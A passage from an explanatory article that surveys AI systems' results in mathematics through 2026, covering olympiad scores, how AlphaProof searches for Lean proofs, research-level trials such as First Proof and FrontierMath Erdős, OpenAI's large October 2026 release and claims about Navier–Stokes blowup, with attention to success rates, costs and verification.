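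In July 2026 Huawei and Xiaohongshu both announced full marks at the Olympiad, which only seven of the 666 students achieved. Xiaohongshu's model was the first to do so, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026), which uses the company's English name. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* reports that the companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the organisers marked its proofs and that the rules banned human intervention. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) explains that this ban covered hints, edits and choosing between several solutions, and notes that neither company had published enough to compare computing power or the number of attempts. Both scores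 come from the companies' own statements, which are weaker evidence than a list from the organisers would be.

Other results from 2026 make full marks believable, though. An investor, Deedy Das, gave the problems to four models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported 42 points for each. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which a proof earned 7 points if it was complete and 0 if any essential step was missing. AI models audited the proofs, and three past medallists reviewed the audits. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved every problem, while eighteen runs with weaker models all failed on Problem 3. Changing only the agent software that ran GLM 5.2 raised that model's average from 20.7 points to 32.0, past the gold cutoff.

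*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) puts the Nemotron entry's computing time at about 4,800 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). That averages 800 GPU-hours per problem, while a student has an average of an hour and a half. The system got full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two, for a total of 30 points, which would not have earned gold a year earlier.

### The Putnam competition

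The Putnam is a yearly twelve-problem competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. PutnamBench collects past Putnam problems, stated in Lean, and the number that provers can solve has risen very quickly. ByteDance's Seed-Prover proved 331 of 657 problems in July 2025, while the best earlier result that ByteDance cites was 86. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes a system that runs general language models in repeated rounds of solving and reviewing, and claims that it had proved all 672 problems in the enlarged collection by October 2026.

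So PutnamBench can no longer separate the best provers. The perfect score is also less impressive than it sounds, because solutions to old Putnam problems are easy to find in books and online, and a model that has read one only has to translate it into Lean. The December 2025 competition was a better test because its problems were new. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 in Lean, and AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026).

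### How AlphaProof works

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof in detail. AlphaProof is built around a neural network with 3 billion adjustable numbers, which is small for a language model. The network takes as input the current state of an unfinished Lean proof, meaning the facts available so far and the goals that remain. It suggests tactics to try next and estimates how many more steps the proof needs.

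The network first learned to predict text from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematics. It then trained on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib. This taught it the Lean language but did not make it good at olympiad problems.

**Making the problems.** Experts translated about 2,500 problems into Lean by hand, and the team used these translations to train a version of Google's Gemini model to translate more. AlphaProof tried to prove new translations equivalent to expert ones where those existed, and the translations it proved equivalent became further training examples. The translator turned about a million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem.

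Many of these translations were wrong. On 50 representative IMO problems, the translator got 60% right with one attempt at each, but only a third of the combinatorics problems. These errors do little harm in training, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. Accurate translation matters much more when somebody claims to have solved a particular problem.

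**Searching for a proof.** Suppose the task is to prove that some prime number is larger than *n*. One useful tactic introduces a number *p*, the smallest factor above 1 of *n*! + 1, where *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. The prover must then show that *p* is prime and larger than *n*. Each tactic leads to a new state like this one, where the network suggests more tactics, so the possible proofs form a branching tree.

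AlphaProof can't explore the whole tree, so it scores the tactics and tries the one with the highest score. Leaving out one adjustable setting, the formula is:

score = *Q* + *c* · *π* · √*N* / (*k* + 1)

*Q* is near 1 if the proof seems nearly finished after this tactic and near 0 if it seems far off. *π* is the network's initial estimate of how suitable the tactic is. *k* is the number of times the search has tried this tactic, *N* is the total number of tries from the same state, and *c* sets how much the search favours tactics it has tried less. In an invented example, *c* is 1, *N* is 100, and two tactics both have *Q* = 0.3. The first has a high initial estimate (*π* = 0.6), but the search has already tried it 90 times, so its score is about 0.37. The second has a low estimate (*π* = 0.05), but after only two tries it scores about 0.47, so the search tries it next. The search therefore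 uses the network's estimates but still tries tactics that the network rated poorly.

When a tactic splits a goal into several parts, AlphaProof has to prove all of them. It prioritizes the part that seems hardest, since the easy parts are no use if that one fails. It measures the distance to a full proof by the longest branch alone. If two parts need 3 and 8 steps, the distance is 8 rather than 11, which rewards splitting a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

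**Learning from accepted proofs.** In the main training phase, AlphaProof took statements from its stock and chose at random whether to try to prove or disprove each one. It prioritized new problems and those it solved only some of the time. The network trained on the steps of the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted and ignored failed attempts. This phase took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), or roughly 4,000 chips for 20 days. Producing the Lean statements had taken about 100,000 TPU-days.

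When AlphaProof keeps failing on a hard problem, Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of it, including simpler cases, generalizations and possible lemmas. AlphaProof then repeats its training on these variants and the original problem together, until it is specialized for that problem. This process took two to three days for each problem it solved in 2024.

Some olympiad problems ask for an answer as well as a proof ("find all numbers such that..."), so a prover needs a candidate answer before it can start. Gemini proposed 500 candidates for each of these problems, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each one. This eliminated 99% of the wrong candidates for Problem 1 but only 7% for Problem 6.

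Extra computing power improved AlphaProof's results, but with steeply diminishing returns. Hubert and colleagues tested it on 258 past non-geometry IMO problems and on 189 Putnam problems that they had kept out of its training.

| Average computing per problem | Past IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
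| 500 TPU-days, with training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Increasing the budget 360,000-fold, from the smallest to the largest, roughly doubles the number of Putnam problems solved. If research problems follow the same pattern, computing power could become a constraint, although later systems may do much more with the same chips.

### Geometry and combinatorics

AlphaGeometry 2, not AlphaProof, solved the 2024 geometry problem, because Mathlib lacked much of the geometry that olympiads use and many of the problems were impractical even to state. AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that derives consequences by fixed rules. When the engine can make no further progress, the model suggests an extra point or line. For the 2024 problem, it added a point that made a right angle and created several pairs of similar triangles, and the rest of the proof followed.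 ByteDance and Harmonic also built separate geometry programs, and ByteDance's solved the 2025 geometry problem in two seconds.

This partly supports the idea that AI gets further where Mathlib is strong. Mathlib's gap in geometry stopped AlphaProof, but the companies used a different kind of exact checking instead, and geometry became the subject solved fastest.

Combinatorics was the weak subject for formal provers. At its largest budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of past IMO problems in number theory but only 20.3% of those in combinatorics. Seed-Prover proved 72 of 85 past algebra problems but only 7 of 14 in combinatorics. Combinatorics problems often describe an invented game or arrangement in everyday words, which is easy to picture but awkward to write in Lean. In 2024, experts spent a day trying to formalize Problem 5 without success. So some of the weakness probably comes from translating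 the problems into Lean rather than from the mathematics.

### Planning in prose and proving in Lean

AlphaProof builds its proofs one tactic at a time. The 2025 Lean systems work more like people, who usually start with a rough plan and fill in the details later.

Aristotle starts by writing an informal proof. It breaks the argument into lemmas with very short proofs, translates the statement of each lemma into Lean, and uses Lean's error messages to correct the translations. A tree search much like AlphaProof's then tries to prove the lemmas. If the theorem remains unproved, Aristotle marks which lemmas were proved and writes a new list that keeps those and adds others. Harmonic instructs the model to consider both that the plan may have been wrong and that it may have been right but with steps that were too big. For the IMO, Harmonic ran many copies of this process with a model of more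 than 200 billion parameters, and retrained the model on its own attempts along the way.

Lean exposed an ambiguity in Aristotle's draft proof for Problem 4 in 2025, which was about infinite sequences of whole numbers. The draft used "decreasing" for sequences that always go down, sequences that never go up, and sequences that go down at some point. A human grader could easily miss this slip, but in Lean these are three different statements, so Aristotle had to repair the argument while keeping the main idea.

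Seed-Prover writes a whole Lean proof at once, with lemmas first, then revises it in response to Lean's error messages. For one problem from the 2022 IMO, it needed 8,192 independent attempts without revision, but with revision it succeeded on a budget equivalent to 64 to 256 attempts. This is good evidence that feedback from the checker helps a prover that already works in Lean, but it doesn't show whether the same model would have done better in prose.

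On the hardest problems, Seed-Prover makes about 5,000 conjectures before it has a plan, for example that an unknown function never takes the same value twice, and tries to prove or disprove each one. The proved ones go into a shared pool, which can grow to several thousand facts over a few days. Seed-Prover then picks a few hundred for the final attempt, favouring lemmas that it proved in only a few of its attempts, because ByteDance found that these were often the crucial ones.

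Some simple arguments are hard to write in Lean. Problem 1 is supposed to be one of the easier problems, yet it was the one that Seed-Prover finished after the deadline in 2025. It concerns lines through a triangle of points, and a natural proof uses the fact that a line can cross at most two sides of a triangle. This is obvious from a drawing but tedious to prove in Lean, and Aristotle avoided it with an unusual argument about permutations. ByteDance also found that some fairly simple questions from American school contests were among the hardest in its tests, because the obvious argument was hard to express formally.

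Systems that plan in prose and prove in Lean can also produce a formal proof that doesn't match the plan. *Magenta* (2026) describes a system that used another language model as a judge on the 2026 IMO problems. After Lean accepted a proof, the judge compared it with the original question and the informal solution, and rejected it if the formal version left out part of the argument. This comparison is much less certain than the Lean kernel's proof check because a language model makes it.

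### What the prose results mean for formal checking

AI systems did not need a proof assistant to reach gold-medal standard in 2025. Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's models solved the same five problems as Aristotle, a Lean system, and did so in hours, without starting from formal statements or producing formal proofs. The Lean systems were not clearly ahead, which suggests that formal checking is not what makes AI good at mathematics.

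This surprised people who worked on provers. Hubert and colleagues' paper, published in November 2025, still describes the IMO as out of reach for language models alone, although two such models had reached gold standard four months earlier. The Seed-Prover report similarly argues that prose gives no clear training signal because nobody can check prose proofs easily and reliably.

The comparison isn't controlled. The systems used different models and different amounts of computing, and the companies revealed little about how they trained the prose models. *AIs score top marks in mathematics* (Wilkins, 2025) reports that some mathematicians were wary for this reason. Google or OpenAI may have used Lean in training, in which case formal checking would have contributed to the prose models' results.

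The Nemotron entry used a panel of language models in place of the kernel. It wrote many proofs in prose, had the panel judge them, and kept the ones with the best average marks. This was good enough to find a gold-standard set of proofs, and for most problems the panel agreed with the official graders. But the panel also approved proofs of Problems 3 and 6 that the official graders thought were worth one point each, and a second set of AI graders made the same mistake. Those were the problems where a reliable check would have been most useful.

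*Aristotle*, a paper from Harmonic, argues that formal proof will remain central because checking a complicated prose proof can be almost as hard as writing one. Harmonic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells a formal prover, but the Nemotron result supports it. At an Olympiad, where experts grade six short proofs, relying on an over-generous AI judge loses a few points, but relying on one to screen thousands of research manuscripts could leave mathematicians with years of extra reading.

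By 2026 the choice between prose and Lean mattered less for the score. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* reports Lean proofs of all six problems from that year's IMO, using either OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol or the open model Kimi K3. Both are general models, unlike AlphaProof, which could only write Lean proofs. This suggests that general ability now carries over into Lean, and that a company can train a strong reasoner first and add the proof assistant afterwards. At olympiad level, formal checking is useful for training a prover and provides very good grounds for trusting its results, but AI could have become this good at contest problems without it.

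### What competitions leave out

A committee chooses the problems, so an olympiad can't test whether a system would ask a question worth answering. The committee looks for problems that are new and hard but have a neat solution using school mathematics, which excludes those that need a long computation or a new theory.

Olympiad contestants know that a proof exists and that a good student can find it in an afternoon, so they can abandon any approach that gets too complicated. Someone working on an open problem doesn't know whether the statement is true, or whether present methods can settle it. AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, which would help with the first difficulty but not the second. In discussing AlphaProof, their own system, Hubert and colleagues also point out that contest problems draw on a fixed stock of concepts, whereas research mathematicians keep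 adding to theirs.

Contest proofs are also short. Seed-Prover's longer ones run to more than 1,000 lines of Lean, compared with 17 million for the Riemann hypothesis. A system that can keep a one-page argument coherent may fail to do so for a proof that depends on hundreds of others, and six short problems don't test for this.

The published record probably also overstates AI's performance, because companies choose what to announce, and a laboratory whose model did badly in 2026 had no reason to publicise it. Olympiad organisers can grade a proof within days because they already have the solutions and a marking scheme. Open problems have neither, so contest results are almost no help in estimating how long mathematicians would take to accept an AI's answer to one.

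## Success rates on research problems

Most news about AI in mathematics reports successes, but calculating a success rate also requires a count of the attempts. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) expresses the claim that AI can do research as a template: some tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, can do some research tasks in some fields, with some rate of success. Trials in 2026 differed so much in these conditions that their success rates ranged from 0% to nearly 100%.

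In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao listed the usual gaps in the evidence. Companies announce successes but not failures, they often leave out the costs, outsiders can't tell how much people helped, and parts of a "new" proof may already be in print. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) summarize his list in *FrontierMath Erdős* and add that hardly anyone compares models on the same problems.

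### First Proof

Eleven mathematicians set up First Proof to test AI on questions from their own research. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, explain that each question came up in the work of someone who had found a proof of about five pages or less but had never made it public. So a model could not have read the answer, but the organizers knew one existed. Most of the questions were lemmas from larger papers. In February 2026 the organizers posted ten of them, with the answers encrypted, and gave everyone about a week to try them.

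Howlett (2026) reports in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that OpenAI, academic researchers and amateurs all took part in the ten-question test. OpenAI first claimed six correct answers, according to a research roundup by Anthropic (2026), but revised this to at least five after hearing from experts (The Sociable, *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, 2026). Nobody graded the answers formally or checked how much help the models had received. The organizers said that ten questions without a marking scheme were not a benchmark, so "five out of ten" is a rough indication at best.

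Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) were much stricter with the second batch, in June 2026. In *First Proof Second Batch*, they describe running every test themselves, on ten new problems, with a 24-hour limit and no human help. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three university "harnesses", which are programs that call public models many times and combine the results. Thirty specialists then refereed the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written each one. Nature called the second batch the first test to combine research-level questions, answers that were not in the training data, and formal grading by mathematicians.

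On seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four systems produced a proof that the referees considered essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. The best single model did so on six or seven, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. On two other problems the best attempt needed major repairs. On the last, in metric geometry, no system made substantial progress.

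Even if the ten problems had been a random sample, seven successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The problems' authors had first tried them on several public models with a 30-minute limit, and those models solved none of the ten, which probably makes the set harder than a typical collection of lemmas. But the organizers also required a human proof of at most eight pages, which makes the set easier than the main theorems of most papers.

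The time people had taken to solve a problem was a poor predictor of whether the systems could solve it. The metric geometry problem had taken its author about two weeks, at a third of his working time. A team of three had needed four to five weeks to solve a problem about random processes, and one system solved it by a different method that impressed the referees.

Passing grades also went to quite different achievements. Richard Schwartz had recently proved that a paper Möbius band (a strip with a half-twist and its ends joined) must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. He set a variant with different rules for bending the strip, so that nobody could just cite his theorem. He wrote beforehand that he would be "wildly impressed" by a solution unlike his own. Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting his published proof. One solution followed his paper line by line in places,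 down to the labels, without citing it. It still passed because the organizers had told referees not to fail a correct proof for bad citations.

Another problem had been only partly solved by the people who set it. It concerns coins that each land heads with probability *p* and have weights adding up to 1, and asks for which *p* the heads weigh at least *p* in total with probability at least *p*. The human authors had proved this for every *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by spotting a connection with a conjecture from the 1980s. One system's answer, which also passed, missed the connection but proved other cases that appeared to be new, including *p* = 2/*k* for whole numbers *k* from 6 upwards.

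Referees repeatedly complained that the systems wrote out routine steps at length and hurried over the hardest one, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the needed result. Such proofs are slow to check because the reader has to find the weak step among pages of correct ones. The harnesses could improve on the model they were built on, but they cost more to run. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $117 for all ten problems, while a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles, built on the same model, cost $4,799.

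### FrontierMath Tier 4

The problems in FrontierMath, a collection from the research organization Epoch AI, require a number or a formula instead of a proof, so a computer can mark the answers without referees. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest part of the collection, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later scored 13% in each of two runs, though the problems it solved differed slightly between runs (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*). In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

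The first and last of these scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch changed the test. In June 2026 it corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven, leaving 43, according to systems-analysis.ru. The faulty problems could have lowered the early scores, since a model gets no credit for a right answer if the answer key is wrong. But this can explain only part of the rise. Even if the best model of July 2025 had solved all 19 faulty problems and been marked wrong on every one, its true score would have been under 45%.

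Contamination is a more serious worry. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 problems that Epoch used in 2025, while Epoch kept the other 20 to itself. Even if all seven problems that Epoch later removed were among those 20, Astra must have solved at least 12 of the remaining 13. So unless Epoch has shared more problems since, access to the answers can't account for the whole score either.

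The score does not measure proof, so a model can get credit for a correct number that it reached by following a pattern it cannot justify. Someone had also already solved every problem, as in First Proof, so a model could rely on there being an answer.

### Sixty-eight open problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website, which listed 1,217 problems in August 2026, 652 of them unsolved. For the benchmark FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom picked the unsolved problems he considered most difficult and interesting. He included only problems whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

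The benchmark consists of 68 statements that a model has to prove or disprove, with both the statements and the proofs written in Lean. The statements cover 65 problems, because a few problems needed more than one. One of those few is to find how many colours it takes to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is thought to be 5, 6 or 7, and each possibility has its own statement.

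Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives results for five models on 68 statements. Each model got one attempt per statement and had to stop after spending $300 or working for 72 hours. Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, and the other four models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Astra's solutions cost $218 and $247 and took 15 and 16 hours.

This is the best-controlled evidence on open problems. Bloom fixed the list in advance, Epoch reported every failure, no human helped, and the models could not have memorized solutions because none were known. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to the setup, and Astra solved three more problems.

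| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of a successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

No successful attempt cost more than $1,384, but Epoch spent over $220,000 in total, about $44,000 per problem solved. Nearly all of that went on failed attempts, including 172 on the other problems. A company that published these five proofs with only the cost of the successful runs would make AI mathematics look many times cheaper than it was. Astra solved each of the last two problems in the table but also failed twice on each, which suggests that a model can fail a single attempt at a problem it is able to solve.

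The 3% probably understates how well Astra would do if it could write its proofs in prose. A mathematician can cite a known theorem in one line, but if Mathlib lacks that theorem, a model has to prove it in Lean from more basic results. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The written proof took 18 pages, and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. A model with the right idea for such a proof could easily spend $300 before it finished the Lean version.

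### Two hundred new conjectures

Most of Bloom's 68 Erdős problems have had decades of attention. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) studied new conjectures instead. They collected these from papers posted online, mostly since February 2026, chose 200 of the papers at random and took one conjecture from each. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted them first, a stronger version attempted the ones Sol left unresolved, and Astra attempted those that still remained.

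The models produced purported solutions to 125 of the 200 problems, 55 of them proofs and 70 counterexamples. Another copy of the same model then reviewed each result, and 84% passed, which leaves about 105, or just over half of the 200. The median cost of an attempt ranged from 41 cents to $1.71, depending on the model.

Much of the gap between half and 3% probably comes from the choice of problems. Nobody had spent decades on these conjectures, and some may have been barely tested remarks at the end of a paper. Several also left out a condition that any specialist would assume. One "counterexample" was the trivial group, which has a single element, and another was a graph with one vertex. Some of the models' outputs described the conjecture as refuted "exactly as stated", and many of these also included a suggested repair, which helps the authors but doesn't answer the question they meant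 to ask.

An AI reviewer classed about 60% of the counterexamples that passed in the first two rounds as "off-the-shelf", meaning a specialist would have them on a standard list of things to try. Those from the third round usually needed more work.

Jenne and colleagues have the best sample of what mathematicians are working on now, but the weakest test of whether the answers are right, because no expert checked any of them. The panel of language models behind Nvidia's olympiad entry approved two proofs that human graders thought nearly worthless, and a reviewer that is a copy of the model that wrote the answer may well miss the same errors.

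### The record on Erdős problems

Outside these trials, the evidence is mostly announcements. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that the model had found papers in which people had already solved them. His website listed a problem as open if he did not know of a solution, so a listed problem may already have been solved. Finding forgotten papers is useful and takes patience, but it is a different skill from proving a theorem.

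In a later search, Google DeepMind's agent tried all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers and staff had put into Lean at the time, and settled nine, or 2.5%. But Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements came from only seven problems, because the collection includes parts and variants. They count four of the seven as unambiguously solved. One of the others asks about the "density" of a set of numbers, a term with several possible definitions. The agent settled two readings of the question, and a third is still open.

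Bloom has long criticized using his website to measure AI progress. He writes that many of the problems AI solved were obscure until the website listed them, and that their solutions were straightforward variations on known techniques. He makes an exception for three, including the unit distance conjecture, which had been the subject of many papers, and he calls their solution a watershed. He estimates that by August 2026 AI had solved only three to five problems as important as his 68. Since he runs the website and has been sceptical of such claims, his praise is fairly strong evidence that those few mattered.

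Two of the three were among ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026. Noam Brown, a researcher there, said the company had also tried other major problems without success, as Zvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. He did not say how many, so the success rate is unknown and could be ten out of twenty or ten out of a thousand.

Epoch has another collection of open problems, with solutions that a computer can check without Lean, such as a graph or a polynomial with certain properties. The problems therefore don't need to be formalized, but Adamczewski and Bloom note that Epoch thinks 10% to 40% of them have no solution of the required kind. If so, even a perfect mathematician could not score 100%. The first one that AI solved was a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson made in 2019 and tried several times to prove without success.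 Brian had rated it "moderately interesting" and expected a solution to be publishable in an ordinary specialist journal (Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*). Most published mathematics is at about that level, so such results may be better evidence about everyday research than the famous ones are.

### The October 2026 release

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is by far the largest set of results. The company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published manuscripts on 372 of them. There were 722 manuscripts because each of the 372 "result families" can include consequences and alternative proofs as well as the main result, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Some reports give the total as 719 because OpenAI withdrew three.

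Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a publication rate of about 9%. OpenAI published only the manuscripts it thought significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the model may also have solved problems that the company left out. The rate also depends heavily on which results count as successes. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%, and that 42% have a complete Lean proof.

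| What counts as a success | Result families | Share of 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A claimed full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

Leech and colleagues also contrast the 9% with the 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. A model is unlikely to have become five times worse within weeks, so the two figures probably refer to different sets of problems or different standards of success. Outsiders can't repeat either calculation without the list of problems the model failed to solve.

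OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that an average result took roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of this at $100 to $1,000. As with Epoch's five solutions, the failures matter more. If each failed attempt used as much computing as a successful one, OpenAI used about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro, or $1,000 to $11,000, for each result family it published. That would still be cheap for research, less than the cost of a few months of a doctoral student's time.

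OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, replied that people should treat this as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results (Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). His caution is justified, because outside experts can check the proofs without the model but can't check how the model found them. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the result families.

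**Errors.** Within a day of releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three over a sign error and revised 14 others. The error was in one manuscript, and the other two used a construction that depended on it, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which draws on reporting by Retraction Watch. The three withdrawals reflect only the fatal errors that OpenAI itself had found by then. Very few people had read the manuscripts, and a company spokesperson said OpenAI had released about half of the results without full verification.

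Errors can also spread from one result to another. The release includes a claimed proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. This would extend a 1970 theorem about whole numbers. The 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release. Nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed those results when Leech and colleagues wrote about the proof. A mistake in either would undermine this proof too, so the 372 families are not 372 independent chances of being right.

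The Lean proofs reduce this risk for the results that have them. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that these make up 42% of the main results, not of the manuscripts. By 10 October no one had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, which requires a separate audit. Someone has to read the proofs of the other 58%. First Proof used three referees per problem, and at that rate the remaining 216 families would need about 650 expert reports, on proofs that are often much longer than eight pages.

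These proportions are also relevant to whether formal checking makes AI good at mathematics. OpenAI released most of the results only in prose and promised to add more Lean proofs as it obtained them, so much of the collection was formalized after it was discovered, if at all. That fits the olympiad results of 2025, with the same caveat that OpenAI may have used Lean in training.

**Quality.** A theorem about the Riemann zeta function, which governs how evenly the primes are spread, impressed mathematicians most. The Riemann hypothesis says that certain zeros of this function all lie on the centre line of a vertical strip, and the new theorem rules them out of the outer quarter of the strip. Earlier results excluded only a thin sliver that narrows along the strip. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said that a human who proved this would instantly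 receive a Fields Medal (Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*). The number theorist Frank Calegari said nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

Opinions differ on how original it is. Leech and colleagues quote one commentator who saw "nothing much" new in the methods, and the manuscript presents its contribution as making two existing techniques work together. Many admired human proofs also combine existing techniques. The theorem has a Lean proof. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so there is little room for a mistake in translating the theorem into Lean.

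But the theorem is poor evidence of what three hours of computing can do. OpenAI says the theorem did not come from the standard procedure, and people edited the text to make it readable. The same caution applies to a proof of part of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem. Both results are exceptional, so they don't show how well the standard procedure usually works.

The rest of the release does not seem to be mostly trivial refutations. Counterexamples make up only 21% of the result families, compared with 56% of the answers that Jenne and colleagues collected. Leech and colleagues also count 90 results on a list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. But AI systems compiled that list, so the figure deserves less weight than a specialist's opinion of a single paper.

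Bloom's 68 statements offer a better check, because he chose them in August, before anyone knew which ones AI would solve. By 29 October people and AI systems had solved 17 of them, and many of the solutions were in OpenAI's release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). This 25% rate isn't comparable to Astra's 3%, because the 17 solutions came from several sources and OpenAI's model did not have to produce a Lean proof for $300. OpenAI also hasn't said how many of the 68 its model tried. But Bloom, who is outside the company, had already listed these problems among the hardest and most interesting, so OpenAI cannot have made them look important after the fact.

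## Navier–Stokes, the Riemann hypothesis and other famous problems

Trials like Epoch's measure how often AI succeeds, but most people have heard only about its results on a few famous problems. Three of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, the Yang–Mills problem and the Riemann hypothesis, are among the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven prize problems. Before 2026 mathematicians had solved only one of the seven, the Poincaré conjecture. The new claims don't give a success rate, but they show some of what people and machines each contributed.

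### Navier–Stokes with an outside force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. Given a fluid's velocity at every point, they determine how that velocity changes. Mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite somewhere after a finite time. Real water never does this, so a blowup would mean that the equations had stopped describing a real fluid.

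On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had found a blowup in a version of the problem where an outside force pushes the fluid. The force has to be smooth, because an infinitely strong push could trivially produce an infinite speed. Charles Fefferman's official description of the prize problem allows a smooth force in a counterexample, so a correct proof would settle the question as the Clay Institute posed it. An example without a force would be stronger, because the fluid's own motion would have to cause the blowup.

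OpenAI's run reportedly used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours and, by one estimate, cost about $15 million. The proof can't be used to check these figures, but if they are right, the run took about 880,000 agent-hours at about $17 each.

OpenAI released both a written paper and a Lean proof. On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the two did not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but the paper may not explain the Lean proof. In *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, the economist Filipe Campante notes that Terence Tao found the proof hard to understand.

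### The dispute with Alpöge and Buckmaster

On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers showing that smooth forces can cause blowup in several related equations, including the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no internal friction. They did not claim to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem itself, but they believed they could solve a version with weaker friction and were waiting for Lean to finish checking the proof.

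Alpöge and Buckmaster credited the basic approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years constructing blowups with outside forces. They worked out the details over many rounds with language models, and Tao thought their method was in principle not far from Navier–Stokes (Quomodocumque's *Finite-time blowup*).

The two announcements led to a public quarrel. Buckmaster alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Hindustan Times reported that Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". Alpöge had done the work in a personal capacity and later praised OpenAI's taste in mathematics.

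The dispute makes it harder to say what the agents achieved alone. Two mathematicians using language models had come close to the same result with an approach that other people had pioneered. If the two groups worked independently, earlier human work had probably brought the problem within reach and deserves much of the credit. OpenAI's agents still went further than anyone else had by that date.

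### Fluids without a force

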